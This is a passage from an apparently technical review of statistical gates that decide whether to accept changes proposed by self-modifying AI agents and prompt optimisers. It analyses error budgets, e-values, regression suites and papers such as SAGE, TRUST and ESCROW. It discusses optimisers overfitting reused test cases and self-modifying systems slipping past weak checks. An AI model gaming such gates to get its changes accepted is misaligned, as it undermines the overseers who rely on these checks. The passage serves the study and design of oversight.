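| SpreadsheetBench | 17.4% | 0% | 1.4 points | 2.6 points |
| SearchQA | 4.0% | 2.5% | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| OfficeQA | 41.5% | 0% | 8.9 points | 12.8 points |
| ALFWorld | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.5 points | 6.8 points |

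SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, it scored 8.73 points higher than SkillOpt's rule, and 6.20 points higher without the significance test. With DeepSeek-V4, the LiveMath score rose from 34.15 to 48.78 and the OfficeQA score from 32.93 to 45.12.

Pairing alone cannot change a decision, although Wang and colleagues credit it with the 6.20 points. An average rises exactly when an edit fixes more items than it breaks, so with λ at 1 and no cap, the paired rule makes the same decisions as SkillOpt's. The 6.20 points must come from a λ above 1, the cap or chance differences between runs. Wang and colleagues do not report the values of λ, τ or α, so readers cannot tell how much each source contributed.

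The fall in the regression rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because SAGE caps the same fraction that the rate measures. If Wang and colleagues measured the rate on the validation items, it was almost guaranteed to fall. Final scores are better evidence, and they don't closely follow the regression rates. SpreadsheetBench had over four times the regression rate of SearchQA under SkillOpt's rule, but less than half the gain in final score.

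### Did SAGE accept any edits?

A gate that rejects every edit has a regression rate of 0%. SAGE's rate was 0% in 13 of the 20 combinations, and the paper does not report how many edits the gate accepted. The gate must have accepted at least one edit in each of the other seven, since they had regressions. The paper also omits the starting document's scores, which would show how well an agent performs if the gate rejects everything.

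Yang and colleagues' results with a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 offer a rough guide.

| Benchmark | No skill document (Yang and colleagues) | SkillOpt (Yang and colleagues) | SkillOpt (Wang and colleagues) | SAGE (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 31.2 | 41.6 | 40.3 | 57.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 38.2 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| SearchQA | 72.7 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
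| OfficeQA | 45.9 | 47.1 | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| ALFWorld | 59.7 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 72.9 |

On OfficeQA, SAGE's score is only 1.5 points above the score with no skill document, so rejecting every edit could explain most of its advantage there. On LiveMath, SAGE's score of 57.1 is so far above 31.2 that the gate probably accepted at least one very good edit. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, SkillOpt did better in its developers' own runs than SAGE did in the later paper, which suggests that Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a weak baseline. These comparisons are loose because the two papers may have used different model versions, starting documents and test items.

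The SAGE paper also doesn't report the size of its validation sets. By default, SkillOpt divides a benchmark into training, validation and test items in the ratio 2:1:7. LiveMath has 35 training items, so its validation set would have about 18. On 18 items, five fixes and no breaks is a gain of 28 points. With λ at 2, the smallest passing gain is 44 points. In Yang and colleagues' GPT-5.5 run, the LiveMath score rose 29.3 points with a single accepted edit, so jumps of that size are possible. But if SAGE used such a small set at the 5% level, it would have rejected almost every ordinary improvement.

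Wang and colleagues also don't say whether they repeated any run. The DeepSeek-V4 scores for SkillOpt and SAGE on the four benchmarks other than ALFWorld are all whole multiples of 1/82, which suggests that each comes from a single run on 82 items. If so, SAGE gained three tasks on SpreadsheetBench (3.66 points) and two on SearchQA (2.44 points), and either gain could easily be chance. The other models' scores do not fit this pattern and may be averages. SAGE won all 20 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to luck alone, so it probably did help in these tests, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

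Some of that benefit may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues tuned λ, τ and α on held-out data, while SkillOpt's rule has no such settings. An operator who adopts SAGE would need enough labelled cases to tune the gate as well as run it.

The test also requires every result to be a pass or a failure. If an LLM judge scores refund conversations from 1 to 10, the operator must choose a passing score, and an edit that raises many conversations from 7 to 8 may appear to change nothing. For graded scores, Wang and colleagues suggest a signed-rank test that accounts for the size of each difference, but they have not built it into the gate. They also note that the error limit applies to one comparison between two fixed versions, not to a long series of edits tested on the same validation items.

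## The Statistical Gödel Machine: limiting error over many changes

A gate such as SAGE's limits the chance of error in one comparison, but a controller may make hundreds of them. Suppose an optimiser proposes twenty changes that do nothing, and the gate tests each one independently at the 5% level. The chance that it promotes at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A promoted change stays in the system and the optimiser builds on it, so an operator may want to limit the chance of even one false promotion over the system's lifetime.

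In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody can prove this about a new prompt, so Wu, Yin and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (*SGM*, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and a limit on the total chance of error. They have since revised the paper heavily.

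### Dividing an error budget

The operator chooses a limit on the total chance of error, say 5%, and gives each test a share of it. The chance that at least one test goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the tests are related. If the shares add up to 5%, the chance of ever promoting a useless or harmful change is at most 5%.

The operator rarely knows how many changes there will be, so the shares have to shrink fast enough for an endless series to have a finite sum. One way uses the fact that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The share for test number t is

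α_t = 0.05 × 6 / (π² × t²)

The first change gets 0.030 and the tenth gets 0.0003. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues use a simpler rule, 0.05 / (t(t + 1)), which gives the first change 0.025 and the tenth 0.00045. An operator who will run at most twenty tests can give each one 0.0025.

The sum is easy to get wrong. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that one plausible schedule adds up to 1.69 times the intended total, so a promised 5% limit would really be about 8.5%.

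A controller can save its error budget by first screening candidates on a separate, smaller set of cases, which uses none of the budget. Only promising candidates go on to the confirmation test, which uses its full share of the budget even if the candidate fails.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

The share determines how strong the evidence must be. One way to measure the evidence is with an e-value, the winnings from bets like those in Li's drift monitor. The controller can check the e-value after every case.

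As in SAGE's test, only the cases where incumbent and candidate differ count. The controller starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each differing case, stakes a fraction λ of what it has on the candidate. If the candidate fixes the case, the controller wins the amount of the stake, and if the candidate breaks it, the controller loses the stake. After w fixes and l breaks, it has

E = (1 + λ)^w × (1 − λ)^l

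This amount is the e-value. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each case where the two differ is at best a fair coin toss, so on average the controller ends with no more than it started with.

Suppose the controller stops as soon as it has 20 units. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable, so it still ends with at most 1 unit on average. If it reached 20 units more than 1 time in 20, those wins alone would bring the average above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20, and by the same argument the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α.

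If half the money is staked each time, every fix multiplies the total by 1.5. Eight fixes in a row multiply it by 25.6, which is enough to pass at the 5% level. Under the first schedule, the tenth change needs a multiple of about 3,290, which takes 20 fixes in a row.

| Change | Share of the error budget | Money needed | Straight fixes needed when betting half | Straight fixes needed in an exact test |
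|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested alone | 0.05 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 1st | 0.030 | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 132 | 13 | 8 |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 3,290 | 20 | 12 |
| 100th | 0.000003 | 329,000 | 32 | 19 |

The exact test in the last column needs fewer fixes because the operator checks the results only once, after a number of cases set in advance. An operator who always runs the whole test set gains nothing from betting and should use the exact test.

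The size of the stake also affects which improvements the test can detect. In this example, a break halves the money, so the refund candidate with eight fixes and two breaks ends with 6.4 units and fails. At this stake, the money tends to grow only if the candidate fixes more than about 63% of the differing cases. With smaller stakes, the test can detect weaker improvements but takes longer.

The 2025 version of the Statistical Gödel Machine bet all its money on each case, so with pass-or-fail cases a single break would permanently reduce the money to zero. It also carried the money over from one candidate to the next, so winnings from a good change could help a useless one get accepted. In the revised tests, each candidate starts again with one unit.

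### How a strict budget slows improvement

Later changes need more evidence. For an 80% chance of detecting the same improvement, the tenth change needs about three times as many cases as a single test at the 5% level, and the hundredth needs between four and five times as many. An operator with plenty of labelled cases could meet this requirement, but improvements usually get smaller as a system gets better, and smaller improvements need more cases to detect.

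A fixed test set can eventually stop all promotions. Suppose the incumbent and candidate never differ on more than 30 cases. Even if the candidate fixes all 30, one unit grows to only about 192,000. The gate requires more than that from the 77th change onwards, so no later candidate can pass.

Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly the chance of promotion falls for a modest improvement, one that wins 55% of cases and loses 45%, when each test may use at most 512 cases. They compared their bet, which stakes 20% each time, with the best result any test could achieve under the same limits.

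| Confirmation test | Chance that their bet promotes the improvement | Best chance for any test |
|---|---|---|
| At 5%, with no total budget | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st under the budget | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 10th under the budget | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th under the budget | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would therefore help, but it could not make up for the shrinking shares. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence in each test has a fixed upper limit, a gate of this kind will almost certainly promote only a finite number of changes. Their bound is far too loose to predict when the last promotion will come. An operator can avoid this limit by enlarging the test set over time. Starting a new 5% budget every year also allows more promotions, but the chance of at least one false promotion can then reach 40% over ten years.

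*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that requires enough improvement on tasks the agent used to fail and caps the change on tasks it used to solve. If the operator divides an error budget among the steps, the guaranteed gains add up with high probability. But even for a single test, the guarantee must allow for the whole permitted change on solved tasks being a loss.

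Suppose the cap is 5% and the measurement errors add up to 3 points. An agent that solves 92.4% of its tasks could lose 4.6 points under the cap. Adding the 3 points gives 7.6, which is the agent's entire failure rate. Above that success rate, the gate cannot verify any improvement. Cai and colleagues raise this limit with a second rule that uses each candidate's measured losses, although the remaining gains are small and take more cases to confirm.

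### Testing the Statistical Gödel Machine

The 2025 version reported that the machine had certified a 5.5-point gain for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. The revision puts the gain at 1.5 points over 30 properly matched pairs of training runs, and explains that the earlier figure used a different baseline. It also withdraws a claimed success on a simpler set of images, because the reported lower limits on the gain were negative. Wu and colleagues now treat all these early results as exploratory.

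The new experiments are better controlled. In one, the system chooses how finely to divide a curve when estimating the area under it. When it adopted every change that passed a quick screen, 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs included a harmful change. With the full gate, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the system needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level also avoided every harmful change, with slightly fewer evaluations and almost the same success rate.

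A second simulation measured the effect of adding the total error budget to separate tests at 5%. Each run included 40 proposals, some helpful, some useless and some harmful.

| Size of the larger improvements | Rule | Runs with a false promotion | Improvements promoted per run | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Each test at 5% | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Total budget of 5% | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
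| 0.10 | Each test at 5% | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Total budget of 5% | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

When the improvements were small, the total budget reduced the system's progress by three-quarters, and the errors it prevented did almost no damage. Separate tests promoted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000, and their other false promotions were changes with no effect. A useless line in a prompt uses a few tokens and makes later edits slightly harder, so many operators would rather accept a few such lines than lose that much progress.

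The separate tests made far fewer errors than the 64% at the start of this section would suggest. Each run had about 12 useless proposals, and the quick screen removed more than two-thirds of them. The error rate per confirmation test also works out at about 1%, well below the permitted 5%. A total error budget would help more where useless proposals are more common or the test is less cautious. *Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* describes streams of 200 proposals in which 6.1% of the edits promoted by naive repeated testing were harmful, compared with 0.008% of those promoted by an e-value gate with a total error budget.

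Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on an image classifier during training. In each round, the system trained three copies of the current model further at different learning rates (the size of each training step) and sent the best one to the gate. The gate tested it on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws where its parent was wrong, and wrong on 954 where its parent was right, so the gate promoted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher than its parent in development, but in the gate's test it was right on only 401 draws where its parent was wrong, and wrong on 405 where its parent was right, so the gate kept the parent. On separate images, the second candidate was only 0.04 points better, so rejecting it sacrificed almost no accuracy. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level would have led to the same two decisions.

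### SEA: a statistical gate that accepted nothing

Sengupta, of JPMorgan Chase, built a larger system called SEA around the same idea. SEA leaves the language model fixed but revises the harness and changes which written strategies the agent receives. One of its controllers proposes changes to the harness, such as a different limit on the number of steps, and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It adopts a change only if a conservative estimate of the gain exceeds a set threshold, and each test uses part of a total error budget.

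Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. The control used the same surrounding software with SEA's algorithms turned off. With the algorithms on, the agent solved 28 tasks instead of 24 using GLM 5.2, and 34 instead of 29 using GPT-5.5.

Sengupta had turned off the statistical gate on harness changes to save time, so these gains are not evidence for it. A round with that gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven for the rest of the controllers together. When he ran the gate alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no changes, which left the agent effectively the same as the control. The agent solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control in its own run and two more than the full system. Since two runs of the same configuration can differ by seven tasks, gains of four and five could easily be chance. Sengupta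 acknowledges that every result comes from a single run.

A simpler check in SEA, which tested a proposed repair on recorded failures, was more useful. About half of the edits suggested in one part of the system could not be applied to the code, mainly because they referred to code that an earlier patch had already replaced. The cause had appeared to be plus and minus signs that the model had copied from a listing of changes. SEA tested a step to remove the signs on 34 recorded failures and rejected it because it helped with none of them.

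### Limiting the share of bad updates

An operator who expects to promote many changes may care more about the proportion that are bad than about whether any are. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a gate called TRUST that limits this proportion using statistical methods for testing many hypotheses at once.

TRUST also divides up a budget, but each accepted update makes the next test easier. In the experiments, the budget was 0.30 over 30 rounds. With equal shares, the error level for a round is

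α_t = 0.01 × (number of updates accepted so far + 1)

The first test therefore requires an e-value of 100. After four acceptances, the requirement falls to 20, because one bad update is a smaller share of five accepted updates than of one. A language model can allocate more of the budget to promising candidates. It does this before it receives the test results, so a poor allocation can waste budget but cannot invalidate the guarantee.

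Gao and colleagues prove that the expected share of unacceptable updates among those accepted stays within the budget, provided that their correction for reused test cases is large enough. They also prove that, as the test sets grow, the gate accepts nearly every real improvement. In the experiments, however, an update counted as unacceptable only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points, and the guarantee allowed up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to be that bad. Several losses of 9 points could therefore add up without any of them counting as unacceptable.

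This tolerance also makes the test easier to pass, so even a change that does nothing can pass. When the incumbent and candidate get the same score on a case, TRUST counts the tie as evidence that the candidate is not 10 points worse. If the controller stakes half its money each time, 86 ties in a row are enough to reach an e-value of 100, before the correction for reused cases.

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three benchmarks with two models, running each combination five times. The averages were as follows.

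| Gate | Gain on held-out tasks | Accepted updates that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| *PACE*, which tests each candidate separately | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

TRUST gained more than *PACE* in all six benchmark-model pairs. It beat the keep-if-higher rule by only 1.2 points on average and lost to it in two pairs, but the score under that rule fell by as much as 8.5 points along the way. For a system that is serving customers during these changes, avoiding such falls may matter more than the final gain.

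Out of 1,800 proposals, the two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three. Much of the blame lies with the tests, which come from the 2025 paper. The Hoeffding test subtracts a margin from the average gain and accepts the candidate only if the result is above zero. For n pass-or-fail cases, the margin is

2 × √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

With 200 cases and the 5% budget described earlier, the Hoeffding test would require a gain of 18.7 points for the first change and 28.5 for the tenth. An exact test with the same budget could accept gains of 3 and 6 points if the candidate failed no case that the incumbent passed. The Hoeffding margin is large because it allows for the greatest possible variation, even though the incumbent and candidate usually agree on most cases. The comparison therefore shows that Hoeffding tests are too weak for small test sets, but it is weaker evidence about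 the value of a total budget.

### Reused test cases

An error budget accounts for how many tests the controller runs, but not how much the optimiser learns from them. If the optimiser can see which of 200 saved refund tickets each candidate failed, it can keep adding lines to the prompt for those particular tickets until the assistant handles them all. The assistant may still be no better with new customers, even if every test is statistically sound.

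Wu and colleagues deal with this by limiting their guarantee to performance on a permanent pool of cases. They fix the candidate before drawing cases at random from the pool, so the guarantee holds however often they reuse it. An assistant that has memorised the 200 tickets would therefore count as an improvement, even if it were no better on new ones.

TRUST instead applies a stricter standard to candidates on cases it has used before. At the main setting, this correction lowers the tolerated loss on a reused case from 10 points to 8. On one benchmark, tripling the correction reduced the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement from 23% to zero. But Gao and colleagues have no way to calculate the right correction from data, and the guarantee fails if the correction is too small.

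Fresh cases solve the problem directly when an operator can get them. An easier precaution is to keep the release cases away from the optimiser. SEA's model writes its own tests from the bug report and uses them while working on the patch, and the official tests are used only to measure the finished patch. A gate that returns only "promote" or "reject" also reveals much less about the release cases than one that returns a list of failed tickets, though many such answers can still reveal something.

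### Changing requests and changing goals

A valid test establishes that a candidate was better on the requests the system was receiving at the time, by the score used then. If the food-delivery company starts selling groceries, a change that improved refunds for cold meals may make the assistant worse overall, even though the gate correctly accepted it. The operator may also decide that accuracy matters more than speed, which would make earlier tests of speed little help in choosing which version to keep.

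Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance for drift from the guaranteed gains. If 3% of requests are replaced by new kinds, any version's average score can move by up to 3 points, enough to cancel a guaranteed gain of 2 points. After a large shift, the allowance may cancel all of the guaranteed gains. The operator then has to compare the current version with earlier ones on recent cases.

An update can also cause drift. If the refund assistant becomes more generous, more people may ask for refunds, including some who have no claim. SEA subtracts an amount that depends on how much the update changes the spread of scores, but the operator has to guess how sensitive the system is. Sengupta states that the gate has not been proved safe under this kind of drift.

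### Agents that keep growing

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a further problem in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. A system that can add to itself without limit may become able to fit any set of results, including pure noise. They measure this ability, called capacity, by the largest number of cases the system could fit whatever the correct answers were.

The paper's example is a program that sorts points on a line into two groups with a polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of x. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 points, even random ones. If the program raises the degree whenever doing so improves its score on the available data, it can reach a perfect score without learning how to sort new points.

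Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps the standard guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything it could become. They propose a gate that accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the system's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of available data.

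The theorem assumes independent data from an unchanging source, and it addresses a different problem from testing a candidate for promotion. If the operator tests a finished candidate on fresh cases, the result is valid however complex the candidate is. Capacity matters more when the optimiser learns from a limited set of cases or the gate keeps reusing the same cases, because a larger system can memorise more of the answers.

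The cap is hard to apply to a language-model agent because nobody has a practical way to calculate the capacity of a prompt with tools and a memory. *Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* suggests penalizing each proposed change for the extra tools, memory, data access and autonomy it adds. For the refund assistant, an operator could limit the length of the prompt and the number of stored examples, and require stronger evidence for any change that increases either.

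## ESCROW and related systems: keeping earlier fixes in place

An error budget limits how many bad changes a controller is likely to promote, but it doesn't protect any particular fix. Suppose the food-delivery company has stopped its refund assistant from skipping the identity check. The company wants that fix to stay in place after every later change, including changes that raise the average score.

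### Instructions that help one task and hurt another

Repairs interfere with one another because much of a prompt applies to every request. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) measured this effect on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model ran three sets of 30 cases: extracting data in strict JSON format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about length and layout. Commey then rewrote the prompt in ways that look like general improvements and counted the cases that passed every check.

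| Model and task | Original prompt | Generic rules added to the request | Fuller system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

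The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction from 4 cases to 22 but cut its cited answers from 26 to 9. The fuller system prompt raised Qwen's total from 50 to 65 of the 90 cases, so a gate that compares averages would accept the prompt even though Qwen lost ten cited answers. The guidance in the last column included explicit instructions to respect strict formats and use only the sources, but Qwen still lost five cited answers.

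The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to blame on chance. Even if the rules fixed all four of the original failures, they must have broken 21 other cases. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, four or fewer fixes in 25 changed results would happen only about once in 2,000 tries. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. Much of the extraction gain comes from a weak starting prompt, which often produced JSON with other text around it. Commey ran each case only once, and the citation checks look for citation marks and expected words, which only roughly indicate whether the source supports the answer.

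### Building a golden regression suite

The usual way to protect earlier fixes is to turn every repaired failure into a test. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMO Financial Group, a Canadian bank, does this for an agent that audits the pay slips, tax forms and financial statements in mortgage applications. The agent follows over 100 written skills, which ESCROW revises as complaints and corrections arrive.

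Each ESCROW case contains a diagnostic record, which describes the failure and any known cause, and a task that the agent can run, with a rubric that defines the correct outcome. The optimiser reads the diagnosis, but the agent under test gets only the task, so it can't use the description of its mistake to work out the answer. New cases come from reviewers' corrections, inspection of the agent's logs and policy amendments. At the end of a run, every case that the chosen version passes goes into a permanent regression pool.

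A case for the refund assistant might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and records | A customer wants $18 back for a cold meal; nobody has verified the account |
| Correct outcome | The assistant calls the identity tool, and no refund exists until the check succeeds |
| Category | Identity checks |
| Severity | Blocks release |
| Source | Finance team's report, with the date and the configuration that failed |
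| Policy | The clause that requires the check |

The category means a gate can apply a separate minimum to identity checks, and the severity determines whether one failure stops a release. The policy clause becomes useful when the company changes its rules.

One test case per failure is too few, because an optimiser can satisfy it with a very narrow rule. Commey recommends adding several similar cases after each production failure, along with near misses that need a different answer. For example, a customer returning a damaged item and one who has changed their mind may fall under different policies. For the refund assistant, a good near miss is a customer who has already passed the identity check and should get the money without a second check. Without this case, an assistant that repeatedly asks every customer for identification would still pass the tests.

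Commey suggests a suite of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change. A suite of this size can catch known failures but can't measure small differences in quality. Commey estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 400 to 600 cases per version. This estimate is about right when the success rate is above 90%, but at 80% an unpaired comparison needs about 900 cases per version.

### A floor for every category

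ESCROW runs each candidate on the current cases and on a sample of the old pool. The candidate passes only if, in every category c,

PR_c(candidate) ≥ (1 − ε) × PR_c(baseline)

PR_c is the pass rate in that category and ε is the tolerated loss, 5% by default. The bank uses three categories: routine documents, answers that the documents don't support, and unusual situations that the policies don't cover explicitly. A large gain on routine documents can't offset a collapse in either of the other two. A gate like this would have rejected the fuller system prompt for Qwen, because cited answers fell by 38%.

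The baseline is the skill set at the start of the run, and it stays fixed while the optimiser tries successive edits. If it moved with each accepted edit, every edit could lower the pass rate by another 5%, and after ten edits the floor would be 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the original rate. The baseline does move between runs, because each run starts from the version that the last one chose and scores it afresh. If twelve monthly runs each lost the full 5%, the pass rate would end the year at 54% of its starting value. An operator can prevent this by also setting an absolute minimum for each category.

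A more immediate weakness of the formula is that it scores old and current cases together. Suppose a category has 70 current cases and 35 old ones, and the baseline solves 30 of the current cases and all the old ones. Its total is 65, so a candidate needs at least 62 to pass. A candidate that solves 50 current cases and only 15 old ones also scores 65, so it passes despite breaking 20 earlier repairs. A separate 5% tolerance for the old cases would allow it to break only one.

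The pass rate also understates unreliability. Shu and colleagues report pass@3, which counts a case as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts. If the agent's success rate on a document falls from 99% to 60%, its expected pass@3 is still 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Requiring success in all three attempts would suit a regression test better, since the bank presumably wants the first audit of a document to be right.

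#### What the floor and the pool achieved

On 210 held-out cases, the skills that ESCROW revised scored 80.0%, compared with 71.0% for AutoSkill, another automatic editor, and 60.0% for skills that the bank's experts edited by hand. The lead over AutoSkill was statistically significant in a paired test (p = 0.0026).

The floors' contribution to this result is unclear. In one run, the gate rejected four of nine candidates. All four beat a version already in contention on total accuracy and cost, but fell too far in one category. Yet removing the floors lowered the final score only from 76.2% to 74.3%, or four cases in 210, and allowing no loss at all gave 74.8%. These runs used 40 current cases, about 13 per category. Since 5% of 13 is less than one case, the 5% and 0% settings were nearly the same rule, and the difference between their results is probably due to chance.

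The evidence for the pool of earlier cases is much stronger. The researchers replayed four successive 15-day periods of production feedback, each with 210 cases, and ran ESCROW with and without this pool.

| Round | All cases so far, with pool | All cases so far, without pool | Held-out cases, with pool | Held-out cases, without pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8% | 85.7% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 83.6% | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.5% |
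| 3 | 84.1% | 76.7% | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Without the pool, the agent lost about 16 points on earlier cases while its held-out score rose slightly. An operator who watched only the held-out score would have missed the loss. By the fourth round, the gap on earlier cases was 13.8 points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 18. The pool did not noticeably slow the agent's learning on new cases.

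ESCROW uses the pool of old cases in two ways. It tests candidates on them, and it shows a few of them to the model that rewrites the skills, as examples of behaviour to preserve. The experiment removed both uses at once, so their effects can't be separated. The improvement may come mostly from the examples, which would help operators because examples cost far less than extra tests.

### How often an old case gets tested

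Running the agent on test cases costs ten to a hundred times as much as the rest of ESCROW's loop, so the system reruns only a sample of old cases, half as many as there are current ones. If each round draws a fresh random share s of the pool, the chance that a given case goes untested for T rounds is

(1 − s)^T

If each round runs a random 10% of the cases, the chance that a given case has never run after 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In a pool of 200 cases, about 24 would never have run. The chance falls below 5% after 29 rounds.

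Even this is too optimistic, because an edit can break a case the day after it passed. The gate has only a 10% chance of running a case in the round when an edit breaks it. If the gate misses the break and the run ends, the broken version becomes the next baseline. A later sample may include the case, but the candidate and the baseline will both fail it, so the comparison will show no loss. An operator should therefore check golden cases against their recorded outcomes as well as against the baseline, and treat any failure by the baseline as a fault to repair.

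ESCROW is more likely to retest a case that an edit broke because it first chooses old cases that depend on the edited skills. By the formula used earlier for soak periods, a sample of 30 such cases has a 96% chance of including a broken one if the edit breaks a tenth of them, but only 45% if it breaks one in fifty. Including a broken case doesn't guarantee rejection, because the 5% tolerance lets a candidate lose four cases in a category where the baseline solves 84 of 105.

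Targeted sampling works for ESCROW because its skills are separate documents. If the company edits the refund assistant's main prompt or changes its model, any case could break, so the whole suite should run. At the finance agent's price of about $1.80 a question, 200 cases would cost roughly $350 per candidate. An operator who can't afford this for every candidate could run all the severe cases each time, sample the others, and run the full suite once before release.

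### Replaying the whole collection

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, use a stricter rule. Their agent writes new instructions for itself after a failure, and a separate program selects which ones to keep. A guard replays every stored case with all the current instructions in force and scores each case from 0 to 1 on several measures. If any case has dropped by 0.05 or more on any measure, the guard fails the whole set of instructions, even if other scores have risen.

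The program first runs a smaller test on each instruction, replaying up to three examples of the failure that prompted it and up to two protected cases, which record things the agent used to do well. Across 16 runs on three benchmarks, 631 instructions improved the original failure in replay. Of those, 211 (a third) also damaged a protected case and would have been kept if the test had checked only the original failure.

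The protection depends on being able to rerun a case. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, replay would have required rebuilding each task's environment, so the program checked the next three sessions for a repeat of the fault instead. It rejected none of the instructions proposed there. For the refund assistant, a reusable case needs to include the state of the customer's account as well as the message, or the test will fail once somebody closes the account.

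Full replay can also miss a slow decline. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, which tests everyday tasks across several apps, the agent scored 1.7 points above an unmodified one in the first quarter of the run and 1.6 points below it in the last, as its active instructions grew from 13 to 70. Every instruction had passed its own test. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the instructions contradicted one another or competed for the model's attention. The guard stores only cases that once triggered a repair and checks each for a drop of 0.05, so it can miss a loss of a point or two spread over many tasks. The trend has a p-value of 0.02, but it is the worst of five examined, and chance alone would produce one that extreme in about a tenth of such sets. The decline is still a good reason to measure average quality on ordinary requests alongside the suite.

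The agent scored higher with the harness in all 16 pairs of runs, and clearly higher in two. The study did not include a version that keeps every instruction without testing it first, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from the instructions. Total spending rose by 72%, and the runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### Why "no case may fail" breaks down

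A gate that requires every test to pass often rejects a good agent, as the example with 112 tests showed, and a larger suite makes this more likely. If the deployed agent passes each of 200 cases 99% of the time, it passes all of them in a single run only 13% of the time. To pass them all in 95% of runs, it would have to pass each case 99.97% of the time.

In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in a system that revises an agent's stored skills. Of 42 test results in which the agent had solved a customer-service task at every attempt, four (9.5%) no longer had a perfect record after an accepted update. When they reran an identical package with no update, 25.9% of the tasks lost their perfect record.

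The 9.5% includes some good luck, because the gate had chosen the accepted updates partly for doing well on the same tasks. The rerun had no such filter, so the comparison doesn't show that updating the agent made it more reliable than leaving it alone. Rejected updates broke tasks at about the same rate as the rerun, which suggests that the gate was mostly sorting lucky runs from unlucky ones. With only 10 to 14 tasks in each test set, two runs of an unchanged package could differ by 12 points. All 18 rejected updates had intervals that included zero, and three later proved to be clear improvements on 86 tasks that neither the optimiser nor the gate had used.

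The same noise may explain some of the 211 instructions that the Self-Healing Harness rejected for collateral damage. If an unchanged agent's score slipped by 0.05 on 18% of protected cases, checking two cases would raise a false alarm a third of the time, which is the rate that Tayebati and colleagues found. They did not replay cases without a new instruction, so nobody knows how often noise alone raises a false alarm. Fixes do conflict, as Qwen's lost citations show, but probably less than a third of the time.

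#### Reruns, tolerances and hard blocks

Rerunning failed cases removes most false alarms and adds very few runs. The table shows how often each of four rules would block a candidate on a suite of 200 cases, if each case normally passes 99% of the time.

| Rule | Nothing has changed | One case now always fails | One case now fails half the time | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, no failures allowed | 87% | 100% | 93% | 200 |
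| One run each, up to five failures allowed | 1.6% | 5% | 3% | 200 |
| Rerun each failure twice, block if a case fails at least two of three | 4% | 100% | 40% | About 204 |
| Three runs each, block if a case fails at least two of three | 6% | 100% | 53% | 600 |

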